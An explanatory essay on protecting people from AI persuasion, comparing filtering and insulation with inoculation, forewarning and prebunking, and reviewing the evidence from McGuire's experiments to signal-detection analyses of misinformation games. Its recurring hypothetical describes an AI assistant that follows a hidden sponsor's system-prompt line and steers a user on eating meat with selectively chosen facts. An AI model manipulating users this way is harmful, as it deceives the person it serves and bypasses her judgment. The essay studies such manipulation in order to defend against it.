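# Training People to Resist AI Persuasion or Insulating Them From It

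## Two ways to protect people from persuasion

There are two ways to protect people from a persuader. Insulation fully or partly keeps the persuader or its messages away from them. Resistance training lets the messages through but prepares people beforehand, so that the messages persuade them less. Psychologists have worked on resistance to human speakers and advertisers since the 1960s. AI systems that hold long conversations with people are a new kind of persuader for both methods to counter.

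Suppose a woman is trying to decide whether it is wrong to eat animals, and she discusses the question with an AI assistant every evening for a month. She does not know that a meat producers' association has paid the company behind the assistant to add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model and users normally never see. The line instructs the assistant to persuade users that eating meat is fine. The assistant answers her questions, remembers what troubled her the day before, and mentions mostly the facts about farming that suit the sponsor.

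Insulation could take several forms for her. A regulator could ban paid instructions of this kind. Her phone could run a filter that blocks the app or cuts the advocacy out of its replies. Or she could decide to think this question through with books and friends instead. If the insulation works, her skill at spotting slanted arguments doesn't matter, because she never sees one. But she also loses whatever else the assistant had to offer, possibly including a good argument for eating meat that none of her friends would have thought of.

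Resistance training would leave the app on her phone. Before the month began, a trainer would spend fifteen minutes telling her that assistants can have hidden instructions. The trainer would also show her a weak version of an argument she is likely to hear, such as the claim that farm animals owe their lives to the demand for meat, and the reply to it. She might then practice on samples of one-sided evidence. After that, she would have the same thirty conversations. Her protection would depend on whether she still recognized the technique on day nineteen, when she was tired and had come to like the assistant.

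### Persuasion, manipulation and the names of the defenses

AI researchers mostly use "persuasion" broadly, to mean changing what someone believes, values or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment, without giving them reasons they can inspect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which is open about its goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. They treat deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a type of manipulation, and they treat coercion as separate because it works by forcibly restricting someone's options.

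The same study distinguishes between harm in the process of persuasion and harm in its outcome. If the assistant plays on the woman's guilt about her farming grandparents and this leads her to a view that happens to be correct, the outcome doesn't harm her. But the assistant has still bypassed her judgment, and according to the study, this wrongs her whatever she ends up believing.

Other definitions emphasize concealment more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation is most dangerous when the target does not fully realize how or why their judgment is shifting. By that standard, the meat sponsor's assistant is manipulating her even if everything it tells her is true.

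The definitions become harder to apply when a statement is true. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, uses the selective choice of facts as its example of a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. In 2021, for example, a *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that officials were investigating. The headline was true, but it implied a cause for which nobody had evidence at the time. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) defines misinformation as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading" partly to cover such cases. A filter that removes manipulation and lets argument through has to decide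 whether such cases count as manipulation, and so does a person trained to spot it.

Forewarning means telling people that a persuasion attempt is coming. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) distinguish warnings that reveal only the intent to persuade from warnings that name the topic and the side. For the woman, the first kind would be "this app may be trying to influence you" and the second would be "this app will argue for eating meat." Neither explains what is wrong with the arguments.

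Inoculation exposes people to a weakened, refuted form of an argument or technique so that they resist the full form later. The psychologist William McGuire modeled the idea on vaccination in the early 1960s. Wood and Quinn left inoculation experiments out of their review because the first message in such an experiment already contains material about the issue, which makes it more than a warning.

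Prebunking is inoculation against misinformation before people encounter it. But according to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, the term is also used for warnings and labels that lack the core of inoculation, which is a sense of threat plus a refutation in advance. A finding about "prebunking" may therefore concern a detailed refutation or a one-line label, so it helps to check which was tested.

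Public-health researchers divide defenses slightly differently, into those that change the system (laws, ranking algorithms, removal of content) and those that change the individual. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that system-level measures could be more effective, but point out that individual-level ones raise fewer problems for free expression and depend less on technology companies' cooperation. This division is similar to the one between insulation and resistance but doesn't match it exactly, because a person who deletes an app insulates herself without changing the system.

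### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after an encounter, and comparing them with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method with British policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a stance, chatted by text with a randomly assigned partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Without a control group, researchers couldn't separate persuasion from changes caused by answering the same question twice.

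Testing a defense requires four groups because training might shift attitudes by itself. In an invented example, people rate the statement "It is acceptable to eat meat," and every group starts at an average of 40.

| | After talking with the persuader | After a neutral chat | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 52 | 42 | 10 points |
| Trained people | 48 | 42 | 6 points |

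Untrained people rose 12 points with the persuader and 2 without it, so the persuasive effect is 12 − 2 = 10. For trained people it is 8 − 2 = 6. The training removed 4 of the 10 points, or 40% of the effect.

Insulation can produce a similar average in a very different way. If a filter stops 70% of the conversations and does nothing to the rest, the average effect falls from 10 points to 3. Most people behind the filter don't move at all, but the others still move by the full 10 points.

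A drop from 10 to 6 is also ambiguous until someone runs the same test with an honest persuader who gives sound reasons. If the honest persuader still gets 10 points from trained people, the training has improved their discernment, the ability to tell manipulative content from sound content. If the honest persuader also gets only 6, the likelier explanation is response bias, a general tendency to call things manipulative whether or not they are.

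The meaning of a persuasion effect depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group static information cards slanted toward one side, so their effect is what a conversation with a covertly instructed model achieves beyond those cards. It is not comparable to an effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured against small talk. Akbulut's team at DeepMind also use the term "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy," because they cannot tell from a shift in attitude whether honest or manipulative tactics produced it. Because giving a rating takes little effort, they asked participants to act on their final stance, in one task by committing money.

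### Why it matters for people who are still making up their minds

In a trial about a false vaccine rumor, the researchers know that a good result is fewer people believing the rumor. The woman with the assistant has no such measure, because she may well be right to change her mind during the month, and nobody can tell her beforehand in which direction. She needs to respond to good reasons and not to the other things that change minds. She is also dealing with a capable persuader, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI has already out-persuaded expert humans in text.

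Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, has argued that the danger exists even without a hidden sponsor. Machine-learning systems behave sensibly on inputs like those in their training but can fail badly on others. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a picture after someone adds noise too faint for a human eye to notice. Engineers call such an input an adversarial example. Dai sees no reason to think human values lack this weakness. On this view, people's values make sense only within a fairly small range of situations, and outside it their reactions may be close to random, however strongly they feel them.

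An AI that sincerely tries to help could accidentally push people out of that region. It might give them power or novelty faster than their moral development can keep up. While searching for what they like best, it might find options that are irresistible to some part of their motivation. If they ask for moral arguments, it might give them ones that are extremely convincing but wrong.

Deliberate attacks are worse, because attack is easier to train than defense. An attacker can check directly whether the target has accepted the value, but a defender must tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how. Dai considers cutting off all outside contact but finds the drawbacks too great. The ban would have to cover other people too, since any of them might be passing on an AI's message, and it would badly damage the person's own moral development. People who are certain of their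 values can accept these drawbacks and have their AI block anything that might change those values. People who are unsure and want to keep learning cannot, which leaves them more exposed.

One critic of the analogy replied that humans can reason explicitly and often know when they are out of their depth, and that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very unlike those of their ancestors. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning check each other, often well enough to protect against human manipulators. But both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and Dai suggests that cults and conspiracy theories may be cases where human persuaders already get past both. Another critic asked how anything can corrupt a person's values if those values are themselves the standard. Dai answered that random reactions to unfamiliar situations don't deserve to be called someone's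 real values, but admitted that this is an intuition and not a formal account.

None of this is experimental evidence, and the analogy doesn't show how strong a persuader would have to be before human judgment failed. The claim about attack and defense is better supported because it doesn't depend on the analogy. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) estimated what the attacker's training data would cost. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys about 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid raters who then report their opinions, and a developer can train a model on those reports. To train a model to explain things correctly, the developer needs experts who can check the explanations. A reader of the essay replied that the gap between the two tasks is widest in philosophy, where anyone can report whether an argument persuaded them but there is little agreement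 on what would make it correct. The woman's question about meat is a philosophical question of this kind.

Barnes also uses evolution, but her argument at first seems to support the opposite conclusion. People evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so a short talk with an untrusted stranger should not easily change anything important. She is concerned about bots that people use for a long time and come to trust. One example is a companion bot that, after some months, influences its user about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, while its operator controls its opinions. Another is an assistant bot that proves reliable on everyday matters the user can check, so the user defers to it on matters they can't check. Nothing in the ancestral environment resembled either bot, so Barnes and Dai disagree less than it first appears.

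She put the threat at perhaps a tenth the size of standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended. She saw a larger risk from persuasion if developers solve alignment in a narrow sense while people are still not "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasive AI from corrupting how they reflect. She also expected the fear of manipulation to do damage. Parents who worry about other people's AI have a reason to let their children see only content that matches the family's ideology, and in the extreme case society splits into groups that can no longer reason together.

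### What the comparison has to cover

Barnes listed four interventions: limiting highly persuasive AI or the time people spend with it; learning to recognize manipulative systems and then banning or labeling them; giving people AI filters for what they read; and giving people tools of their own, such as critical-thinking techniques. The first three are insulation, apart from the labels, which are a kind of forewarning. She was most hopeful about recognizing manipulative systems and about filters. She wrote that the personal tools seem "unlikely to scale well," but gave no data and little argument for this.

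To judge whether she was right, we need to know how much of the persuasive effect each defense removes, and whether training removes a fixed number of points or a fixed share. If a persuader has a 30-point effect, a lesson that always removes 4 points is nearly useless, while one that always removes 40% reduces the effect to 18 points.

The two methods also differ in how long they last. The woman's conversations run for a month, and a lesson on the first day may have worn off by the twentieth. A filter does not wear off, but someone has to maintain and update it.

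An adaptive persuader changes its arguments or techniques in response to the person and their defenses. If the person starts to object to one-sided evidence, an adaptive assistant can present both sides and make the case for one slightly weaker. If a filter blocks a phrasing, the assistant can try others until one gets through. A defense that works well against a fixed script could therefore fail against an adaptive persuader.

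Finally, both approaches may block good arguments along with bad ones. A filter may remove them, and a trained person may hear them and dismiss them. For someone still forming a view, losing a sound argument can do as much harm as accepting a bad one, but a trial that reports only how far persuasion fell doesn't show how often good arguments were lost.

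## How inoculation builds resistance

In the early 1960s, McGuire gave students essays attacking beliefs they had probably never heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. The students at first agreed almost completely with these beliefs, but in one experiment a single essay lowered their average belief to the border between "uncertain" and "probably false."

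McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, attributed this to people mostly avoiding counterarguments and not bothering to collect reasons for their beliefs. He called the resulting environment "aseptic" and compared the believer to someone raised without germs, who looks healthy but has never fought off an infection, so the first serious one does great damage. In another article that year, he described these beliefs as "overprotected" and the people who hold them as unpracticed in defending them.

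The original argument against relying on insulation is that it leaves people's resistance untested. If a filter kept every argument for eating meat away from someone who thinks it is wrong, she would stay confident, but nobody could judge from her confidence how she would do if the filter failed. McGuire's remedy was to expose people to weakened versions of opposing arguments, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ.

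McGuire's argument has a gap, though, because he did not compare sheltered people with similar people who had already heard the counterarguments. He inferred from the kind of belief he chose that people had been sheltered, but a belief near the top of the scale also has the most room to fall. In *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, Foster (1968) asked psychology students to write arguments against widely shared beliefs and against more ordinary opinions. They wrote about as many against the widely shared beliefs as against the ordinary opinions, between two and three on average. So the students knew there were arguments against the widely shared beliefs, but they may never have had to answer them.

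### The toothbrush experiment

McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis ran the first full test in 1961. They wanted beliefs as close to germ-free as possible, and after much pretesting they found them in health advice. More than 75% of the students they tested marked the top of a 15-point scale for four statements: that brushing your teeth after every meal is good, that mental illness is not contagious, that penicillin has been almost entirely a benefit to mankind, and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early. McGuire called such beliefs cultural truisms.

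The students thought they were taking a test of analytical skill. In the first session they worked through one of two kinds of defense. A supportive defense gave reasons for the truism without mentioning any disagreement, while a refutational defense mentioned arguments against the truism and then refuted them. McGuire used essays of both kinds in a later experiment on the advice to see a doctor every year. The supportive essay explained that checkups catch illnesses early and reduce epidemics. One refutational essay answered the objection that yearly checkups would overwhelm the medical system.

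Two days later the students read a strong attack on the truism and then rated their own belief. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a thesis on McGuire's experiments, gives the averages:

| What the students received | Mean belief on the 15-point scale |
|---|---|
| No defense and no attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Supportive defense, then attack | 7.39 |
| Refutational defense, then attack | about 10.3 |

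The attack alone caused a loss of about 6 points. The supportive defense prevented less than 1 point of that loss, which was not statistically significant, while the refutational defense prevented between 3 and 4 points, or roughly 60%.

McGuire and Papageorgis also measured belief in students who received a defense and no attack. Belief was higher after the supportive defense, at about 14.3 against 13.9. The supportive defense therefore protected people least even though it left them surest of their beliefs, which McGuire called the "paper tiger" effect. Judging a defense by how confident people are when they finish it can be misleading.

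*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, using one of the original topics, updated from penicillin to antibiotics, and a new one, the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defense. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no defense, 2.40 among those given a supportive essay and 1.40 among those inoculated. Inoculation reduced the loss of belief by a little over a third compared with no defense, a smaller effect than in 1961.

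Two details make this result less secure than the averages suggest. On antibiotics alone, the inoculated students did not do reliably better than students with no defense (a fall of 1.06 points against 1.40), possibly because the sixty-year-old essays were outdated. The researchers also excluded 188 students who rated either belief below 10, but they collected those ratings after the defense. If the refutational essay itself made some students doubt a belief enough to rate it below 10, those students were left out of the results. The remaining inoculated students rated their beliefs slightly lower than the supportive group did before any attack (12.91 against 13.38).

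Fransen's team also had trouble finding truisms. In a pilot test, none of McGuire's original four averaged 13 or higher. Vinson noticed something similar in 1978, when only 20 of the 80 ratings he collected on toothbrushing were at the top of the scale. The theory starts from "germ-free" beliefs, which have never been challenged, and few people today may hold any.

### Arguments nobody had refuted

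An inoculation that only worked against the arguments in the essay would be of limited use, since no trainer can list everything a persuader might say. In a second 1961 experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether the protection extended to other arguments. Some students read refutations of the arguments they would face in an attack a week later, while others read refutations of different arguments.

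Belief was 13.23 without an attack and fell to 5.73 after an attack with no prior defense. Students who had first seen different arguments refuted ended at 8.70, so the defense prevented about 40% of the loss from arguments they had not seen before. According to Vinson, the two groups of inoculated students did not differ significantly.

A third experiment gave a very different result. McGuire held the defense and the attack in a single two-hour session with 168 students. Students whose essay had refuted the attacking arguments scored 12.16, close to the 12.44 of students who faced no attack. But the refutational essay did not protect students who faced new arguments. They scored 9.96, about the same as the 9.94 of students who had no defense.

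McGuire's explanation was that the students needed more time. On his account, a refutation has two effects. It gives people answers to particular objections, which work immediately, and it makes them realize that a belief they took for granted can be attacked. That realization helps only once they have found their own reasons for the belief, which takes a few days when they have never had to defend something like toothbrushing before.

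Part of the same experiment supports him. Some students received a refutational essay and also a supportive one, which gave them the reasons they would otherwise have had to look for. Their belief ended at 11.47 after new arguments and 11.87 after familiar ones. The supportive essay helped only when paired with something that gave people a reason to read it. McGuire then predicted that protection against new arguments would grow for a while before it faded. Vinson reports that in a 1962 experiment the protection was stronger after two days than immediately, as predicted.

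Another test in which the attack immediately followed the defense, in 1964, had less clear results. Refuting the arguments used in the attack reduced its effect by about 60%, and refuting different arguments reduced it by about 30%, but the attack was so weak that neither reduction was statistically significant.

### From threat to resistance

Researchers have since turned McGuire's account into a sequence of three steps. The first is threat, which in this literature means recognizing that one's belief is vulnerable, not fear of harm. The second is refutation, which shows that an objection has an answer. The third is practice, in which the person starts to think of objections and replies on their own. When they face a real attack on the belief, they argue against it instead of accepting it.

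A student might read for the first time that constant brushing could wear down his enamel, in an essay that explains why the worry is exaggerated. He is surprised that there is any case against brushing. Over the next two days he thinks about it again, remembers what his dentist told him about plaque, and perhaps mentions it to a roommate. By the time he reads an essay claiming that brushing damages the gums, he has a response, even though nobody prepared him for that argument.

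McGuire's own work supports the first step fairly well. In an experiment that Vinson dates to 1962, McGuire and Papageorgis warned some students that an attack was coming. Belief after the attack averaged 11.67 with the warning and 10.93 without it. The whole gain came from students who had read only supportive essays, as the theory predicts, because the refutational essays had already alarmed the others. In a later experiment, Anderson and McGuire found that reassuring students beforehand weakened a supportive defense.

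The third step has much less evidence behind it. Papageorgis and McGuire asked students to write replies to the attack, and teachers rated the quality of the replies. Inoculated students wrote slightly more replies, and slightly better ones (3.19 on a five-point scale against 3.01), but neither difference was statistically reliable. They did, however, find the attack less credible. Students with no defense rated its arguments' credibility at 53.69 out of 70, while those who had read refutations of the same arguments rated it at 45.20. Students who had read refutations of different arguments also gave lower ratings than students with no defense.

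Inoculation could produce the same resistance in two different ways. People may learn more reasons for their belief, and so know more about the subject, or they may only come to find the other side less believable, in which case they might resist arguments that should persuade them. McGuire's belief scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but the credibility ratings give some support to the second.

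McGuire expected his results to change for controversial subjects. People who know that others disagree with them do not need to be shocked into taking supporting arguments seriously, and may even avoid an essay that reminds them how strong the opposition is.

Pryor and Steinfatt, whose 1978 experiment Vinson describes, tested inoculation on beliefs of different strengths. For strongly held beliefs, all three kinds of defense gave complete protection, including the supportive one that had failed in 1961. Pryor thought students by then knew arguments on both sides of these issues. For beliefs near the middle of the scale, between 7 and 9, supportive essays gave no protection. Refuting the exact arguments used in the attack still worked, but refuting different ones helped only when the attack followed immediately. The woman trying to decide about meat is in this middle region. Someone could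 still teach her the answers to particular arguments, but she has little wish to defend an existing belief, which is the motive McGuire gave for finding more.

McGuire also thought it risky to assume that his results would carry over to attacks that people seek out, or that come from friends, peers or an authority in the room. His students had read an authoritative essay because an experimenter told them to.

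### Reading, writing and playing

In passive inoculation, people read or watch a refutation that someone else has prepared, while in active inoculation they produce it themselves. The analogy with practice suggests that active inoculation should work better. McGuire and Papageorgis tested both in 1961. Some students read refutational essays, while others received a truism with arguments against it and had to write the refutations.

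Reading refutations protected students' beliefs clearly better than writing them. After the attack, belief averaged about 11.3 among the students who had read refutations and 9.3 among those who had written them. This may be because, according to Foster's account of the experiment, about half of the students who wrote without an outline produced at most one defensive argument.

McGuire later found an exception. When the attack used new arguments, students who had written their own refutations did better than those who had read refutations. He thought that writing leaves people uneasy because they notice how little they have to say, so they look for more. Reading gives them better answers to the objections on the page but less reason to look further. If he was right, the choice between reading and writing depends on whether the trainer knows what the persuader will say.

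Inoculation can also target either particular arguments or persuasion techniques. McGuire's inoculations all targeted particular arguments. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize a method, such as invented experts or a false choice between two options, whatever position it is used to support. *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Inoculation* (2022) lists naming fallacies in advance among the treatments that can have an inoculation effect.

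The best-known example is Bad News, a free online game that is both technique-based and active. The player acts as someone building a fake-news business, choosing posts and headlines and gaining followers by using six techniques: impersonating a trusted source, stirring up emotion, dividing groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting critics and trolling. Players lose followers if they ignore the techniques or use them so crudely that readers notice. In the vaccine analogy, the player's own fake posts are the weakened dose. In several studies, researchers asked players to rate the reliability of headlines before and after the game, and players rated the manipulative ones as less reliable afterwards.

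Technique training has an advantage for open questions because the trainer does not have to decide which conclusion is right. A trainer who gives the woman an argument-specific lesson must take a side on meat. A lesson on recognizing one-sided evidence would help her equally against a meat producers' association and an animal charity.

Fransen and colleagues doubt that technique training counts as inoculation in McGuire's sense. An inoculation about vaccines gives people reasons to believe in vaccines, which they still have when someone attacks that belief, whereas technique training only gives them a way to recognize a bad message. They also point out that researchers usually measure success by how reliable people find a post, and that someone can know a message is misleading and still be influenced by it. The objection is good as far as measurement goes. A game that leads players to rate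 fake headlines as less reliable may also leave them less persuaded by those headlines, but researchers would have to measure belief to show it.

### What the pooled studies leave of the theory

In 2010, Banas and Rains tested the theory with a meta-analysis, which combined the results of separate studies and covered 54 cases. Inoculation worked better than both supportive messages and no treatment. Fransen and colleagues cite its average advantage as *f* = .21 over no treatment and .11 over a supportive message. Researchers conventionally call .10 small and .25 medium on this standardized measure, so inoculation is a modest defense.

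On average, inoculation protected people equally well whether the attack used the refuted arguments or new ones, so McGuire's failure in the single-session experiment was not typical. This is the most important result for resisting a persuader with many arguments, because it means a trainer does not need to foresee every argument.

Other results fit the theory badly. McGuire held that threat drives the process, so messages that create more threat should create more resistance. Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat, or with greater involvement, meaning how much the subject matters to the person. McGuire had also predicted that protection would rise and then fall over time, but they found that it was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and declined after two weeks.

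This contradicts some of McGuire's own data. In one of his 1964 experiments, a high-threat treatment gave significantly more protection than a low-threat one. The meta-analysis includes none of his experiments because he reported too few statistics. The studies that Banas and Rains pooled often dealt with disputed subjects, where people already know that others disagree. Extra threat may add little there, much as the 1962 warning added nothing for students who had read a refutation. It is also possible that most inoculation messages produce similar, mild threat, so that comparing them would reveal little about messages that produce none.

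The evidence that inoculation works is stronger than the evidence for why it works. Refuting a weak version of the other side's case makes people harder to persuade, and the protection extends beyond the arguments they have seen. One explanation is that inoculation alarms people into building their own defenses, but the evidence has not supported two of that explanation's specific predictions, about threat and about timing. Simpler explanations remain possible. People may learn facts that answer more than one objection, or they may form a lower opinion of one side's arguments and keep it when they meet new ones. The equal protection against new arguments is good news if people are learning facts, but less clearly so if they are becoming distrustful, since a general distrust of the other side would also cover arguments nobody has refuted.

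Even the meta-analysis rests on less evidence than one might expect from 54 cases. According to Fransen and colleagues, only about half of the studies included a supportive message for comparison, although the theory's core claim is that refutation builds more resistance than support. Many measured attitudes only after the attack, so their results can't show whether the treatment made people resistant to the attack or had strengthened their belief before it began.

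### Warnings without a refutation

Warning people takes less effort than any other defense. *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Inoculation* treats warnings as separable from inoculation, because a refutation can alarm people without a warning. If the theory of threat is right, a warning without a refutation should still have some effect, provided that people have time to prepare and something to prepare with.

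Petty and Cacioppo (1977), in *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion*, found that students who were warned that a speaker would argue for an unwelcome university rule began thinking of arguments against it in the minutes before the speech, and the speech then persuaded them less. In a second experiment, students who received no warning but were asked to write down their thoughts on the topic beforehand also resisted. Thinking about the topic in advance seems to have produced the resistance, and the warning was one way to prompt that thinking.

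This explains why a warning about the topic needs lead time. Someone who learns the topic only when the speaker starts has no chance to rehearse counterarguments. A warning that reveals only the speaker's intent to persuade gives people nothing to rehearse, so it has to work during the message, by making them listen more critically or resent the pressure.

Earlier reviewers disagreed on how dependable warnings are. Wood and Quinn describe a 1998 meta-analysis of 12 studies in which Benoit concluded that warned people were less persuaded. They contrast it with a textbook by Eagly and Chaiken, who thought the effects of warning people about a topic and a stance varied widely with the details. Petty and Wegener added that both kinds of warning can bias people's thoughts against an appeal. This bias makes people harder to persuade without improving their judgment.

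Wood and Quinn's two meta-analyses explain part of the disagreement by separating a warning's effects before and after the appeal. After the appeal, warned people had generally moved less than unwarned people. Before it, warned people sometimes moved toward the position they expected to hear, mainly when the subject did not matter much to them. They probably did this out of vanity, since people who expect to give in can avoid looking gullible by agreeing in advance, as if they had held that opinion all along. When people cared about the subject, a warning was more likely to prompt them to gather arguments for their own side.

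A label such as "this assistant may try to influence you" could therefore help a person with a settled and important belief, but do little or even backfire for someone who has hardly thought about the question. Its benefit also depends on people thinking the warning applies to them.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

Most people think advertising works on others but not on them. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, suspected that this belief keeps training from working, because people don't bother to learn a defense they think they don't need.

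Researchers taught students a rule for judging advertisements that rely on authority: an authority is worth listening to if the person is a real expert on the product, which an actor dressed as a stockbroker is not. In the first of three experiments, the training made advertisements with fake authorities less persuasive to the students and advertisements with real ones more persuasive. In the second, the effect extended to advertisements the students had not seen in training, and it showed up later and outside the laboratory.

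The third experiment dealt with the illusion itself. The researchers showed students an advertisement with a fake authority and asked how convincing it was. They then told some students to look back at their answers. If they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, an actor had fooled them. Other students only read a statement that people like them were vulnerable. The demonstration produced the most resistance, much more than the statement did.

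This may help explain why Banas and Rains found no effect of threat. A warning that "your beliefs are open to attack" resembles the plain statement, and a reader can agree with it while exempting herself. McGuire's students could not exempt themselves, because they were reading the first objection they had seen to something they had thought beyond dispute. Sagarin's team got a similar effect by using the student's own pen mark on the page. But they tested only advertisements and one fairly simple trick, for which a clear rule separates honest cases from dishonest ones. When a persuader uses true facts selectively, there is no actor to expose, so a trainer would have to find another way to show people that they had been fooled.

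## How much protection prebunking gives

Sagarin and his colleagues tested honest advertisements as well as dishonest ones, so they could tell that their lesson had not simply taught students to distrust all advertising.

Researchers who study prebunking often can't tell whether it improves people's discernment or just makes them more suspicious. They ask people to rate the reliability of posts or headlines before and after the training, or compare ratings from trained and untrained people. Trained people usually rate the misleading items as less reliable, but either effect could produce that result. To distinguish between them, researchers have to include sound items and analyze the two sets of ratings together. The estimate of how well prebunking works depends a good deal on how they do that analysis.

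### Telling discernment from suspicion

Suppose a trainer asks people to flag the manipulative posts in a set. Before training, they flag 60% of the manipulative posts and 20% of the sound ones. After training A, they flag 75% of the manipulative posts and still 20% of the sound ones. After training B, they flag 75% of the manipulative posts but also 35% of the sound ones. A trainer who counted only the manipulative posts would report the same 15-point improvement for both.

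Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to give one answer more often. An operator can catch more planes by getting better at telling them from static, or by calling more blips planes, which also raises more false alarms. *A signal detection approach to understanding the identification of fake news* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to people judging headlines.

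The theory assumes that each post gives the reader some impression of how manipulative it is, and that the reader flags the post if the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Manipulative posts make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The measure of discernment, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who can't tell the two kinds apart. Its formula is:

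d′ = z(share of manipulative items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, where 50% is 0, higher percentages are positive and lower ones are negative. Before training, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(20%) is −0.842, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10.

| | Manipulative posts flagged | Sound posts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
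| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| After training A | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |
| After training B | 75% | 35% | 1.06 |

Training A improved people's discernment. Training B only made them more suspicious, so they flagged posts more readily, but their discernment stayed about the same.

Training B would do more harm in ordinary life than the table suggests, because most of what people read is sound. In a feed of 100 posts with 5 manipulative ones, untrained people would flag 3 of the 5 and 19 of the 95 sound posts. After training B, they would flag about 4 of the 5 and 33 of the 95, catching roughly one more manipulative post but wrongly flagging 14 more sound ones. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, warn that an intervention that raises suspicion could have this effect if it reaches many people.

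Many researchers use a simpler measure of discernment, the average rating of sound items minus the average rating of misleading ones. It would correctly show no improvement from training B, since the gap is 40 points both before and after. But it fails in other cases. A trusting reader who flags 29% of manipulative posts and 5% of sound ones also has a d′ of 1.10. If he becomes more suspicious and nothing else changes, he could flag 60% and 20%. The gap would grow from 24 points to 40, even though he is no better at telling the posts apart. Altay and Pfänder gave this flaw as their reason for reanalyzing the research on misinformation interventions with signal detection theory.

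### The dispute over the games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed data from five papers on two prebunking games. In Bad News, then the best-known success of prebunking, players build a fake-news business. Go Viral! is a five-minute game of the same type about COVID-19. Players rated headlines on a seven-point scale before and after the game, and most of the papers also had a control group that played Tetris or no game. One paper left the ratings of true headlines out of its main analysis, and another did not report them at all, although they had been collected.

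The formula for d′ assumes that people's impressions of true headlines and of false headlines vary equally. That may not hold, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a measure that doesn't need the assumption. They treated each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold, worked out how many true and false headlines passed it, and plotted the results as a curve. The area under this curve is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. Their index of response bias runs from −1, for people who call everything true, to +1, for people who call everything false.

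In one experiment, 96 people played Bad News. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve, went from .73 before the game to .75 after it, which was not a statistically significant change. Their bias index rose from .07 to .24, meaning they had become more suspicious of headlines. Neither measure changed significantly in the control group.

The pooled results were similar. The effects here are in Cohen's d, which measures change in standard deviations and is different from d′. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Discernment, which the researchers call discrimination, rose by 0.17 among people who played the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference of 0.08 that was not significant. Suspicion rose by 0.57 among players and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference of 0.41.

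Modirrousta-Galian and Higham discount the two experiments that had shown clear improvement. In the largest experiment, with 13,564 players, the area rose from .88 to .91. But the true headlines reported well-known events that players already rated as reliable, whereas the researchers had made up the false ones, which were more ambiguous. A game that makes people doubt whatever they are unsure of would lower their ratings of the false headlines but not of the true ones. In the other experiment, Go Viral! players did better a week later, but so did the people who had played Tetris, probably because the headlines in the later test were easier.

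Their evidence that the games raise suspicion is stronger than their evidence that the games don't improve discernment. The figures they report imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 around the difference of 0.08, so the games might have made people slightly worse at sorting headlines or helped them by a useful amount. That range is too wide to support the words "do not improve" in the title.

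The research group behind the games replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. Both games and videos consistently made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without increasing response bias. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes the paper's main graph, which shows trained people performing closer to perfect than untrained people at every level of suspicion.

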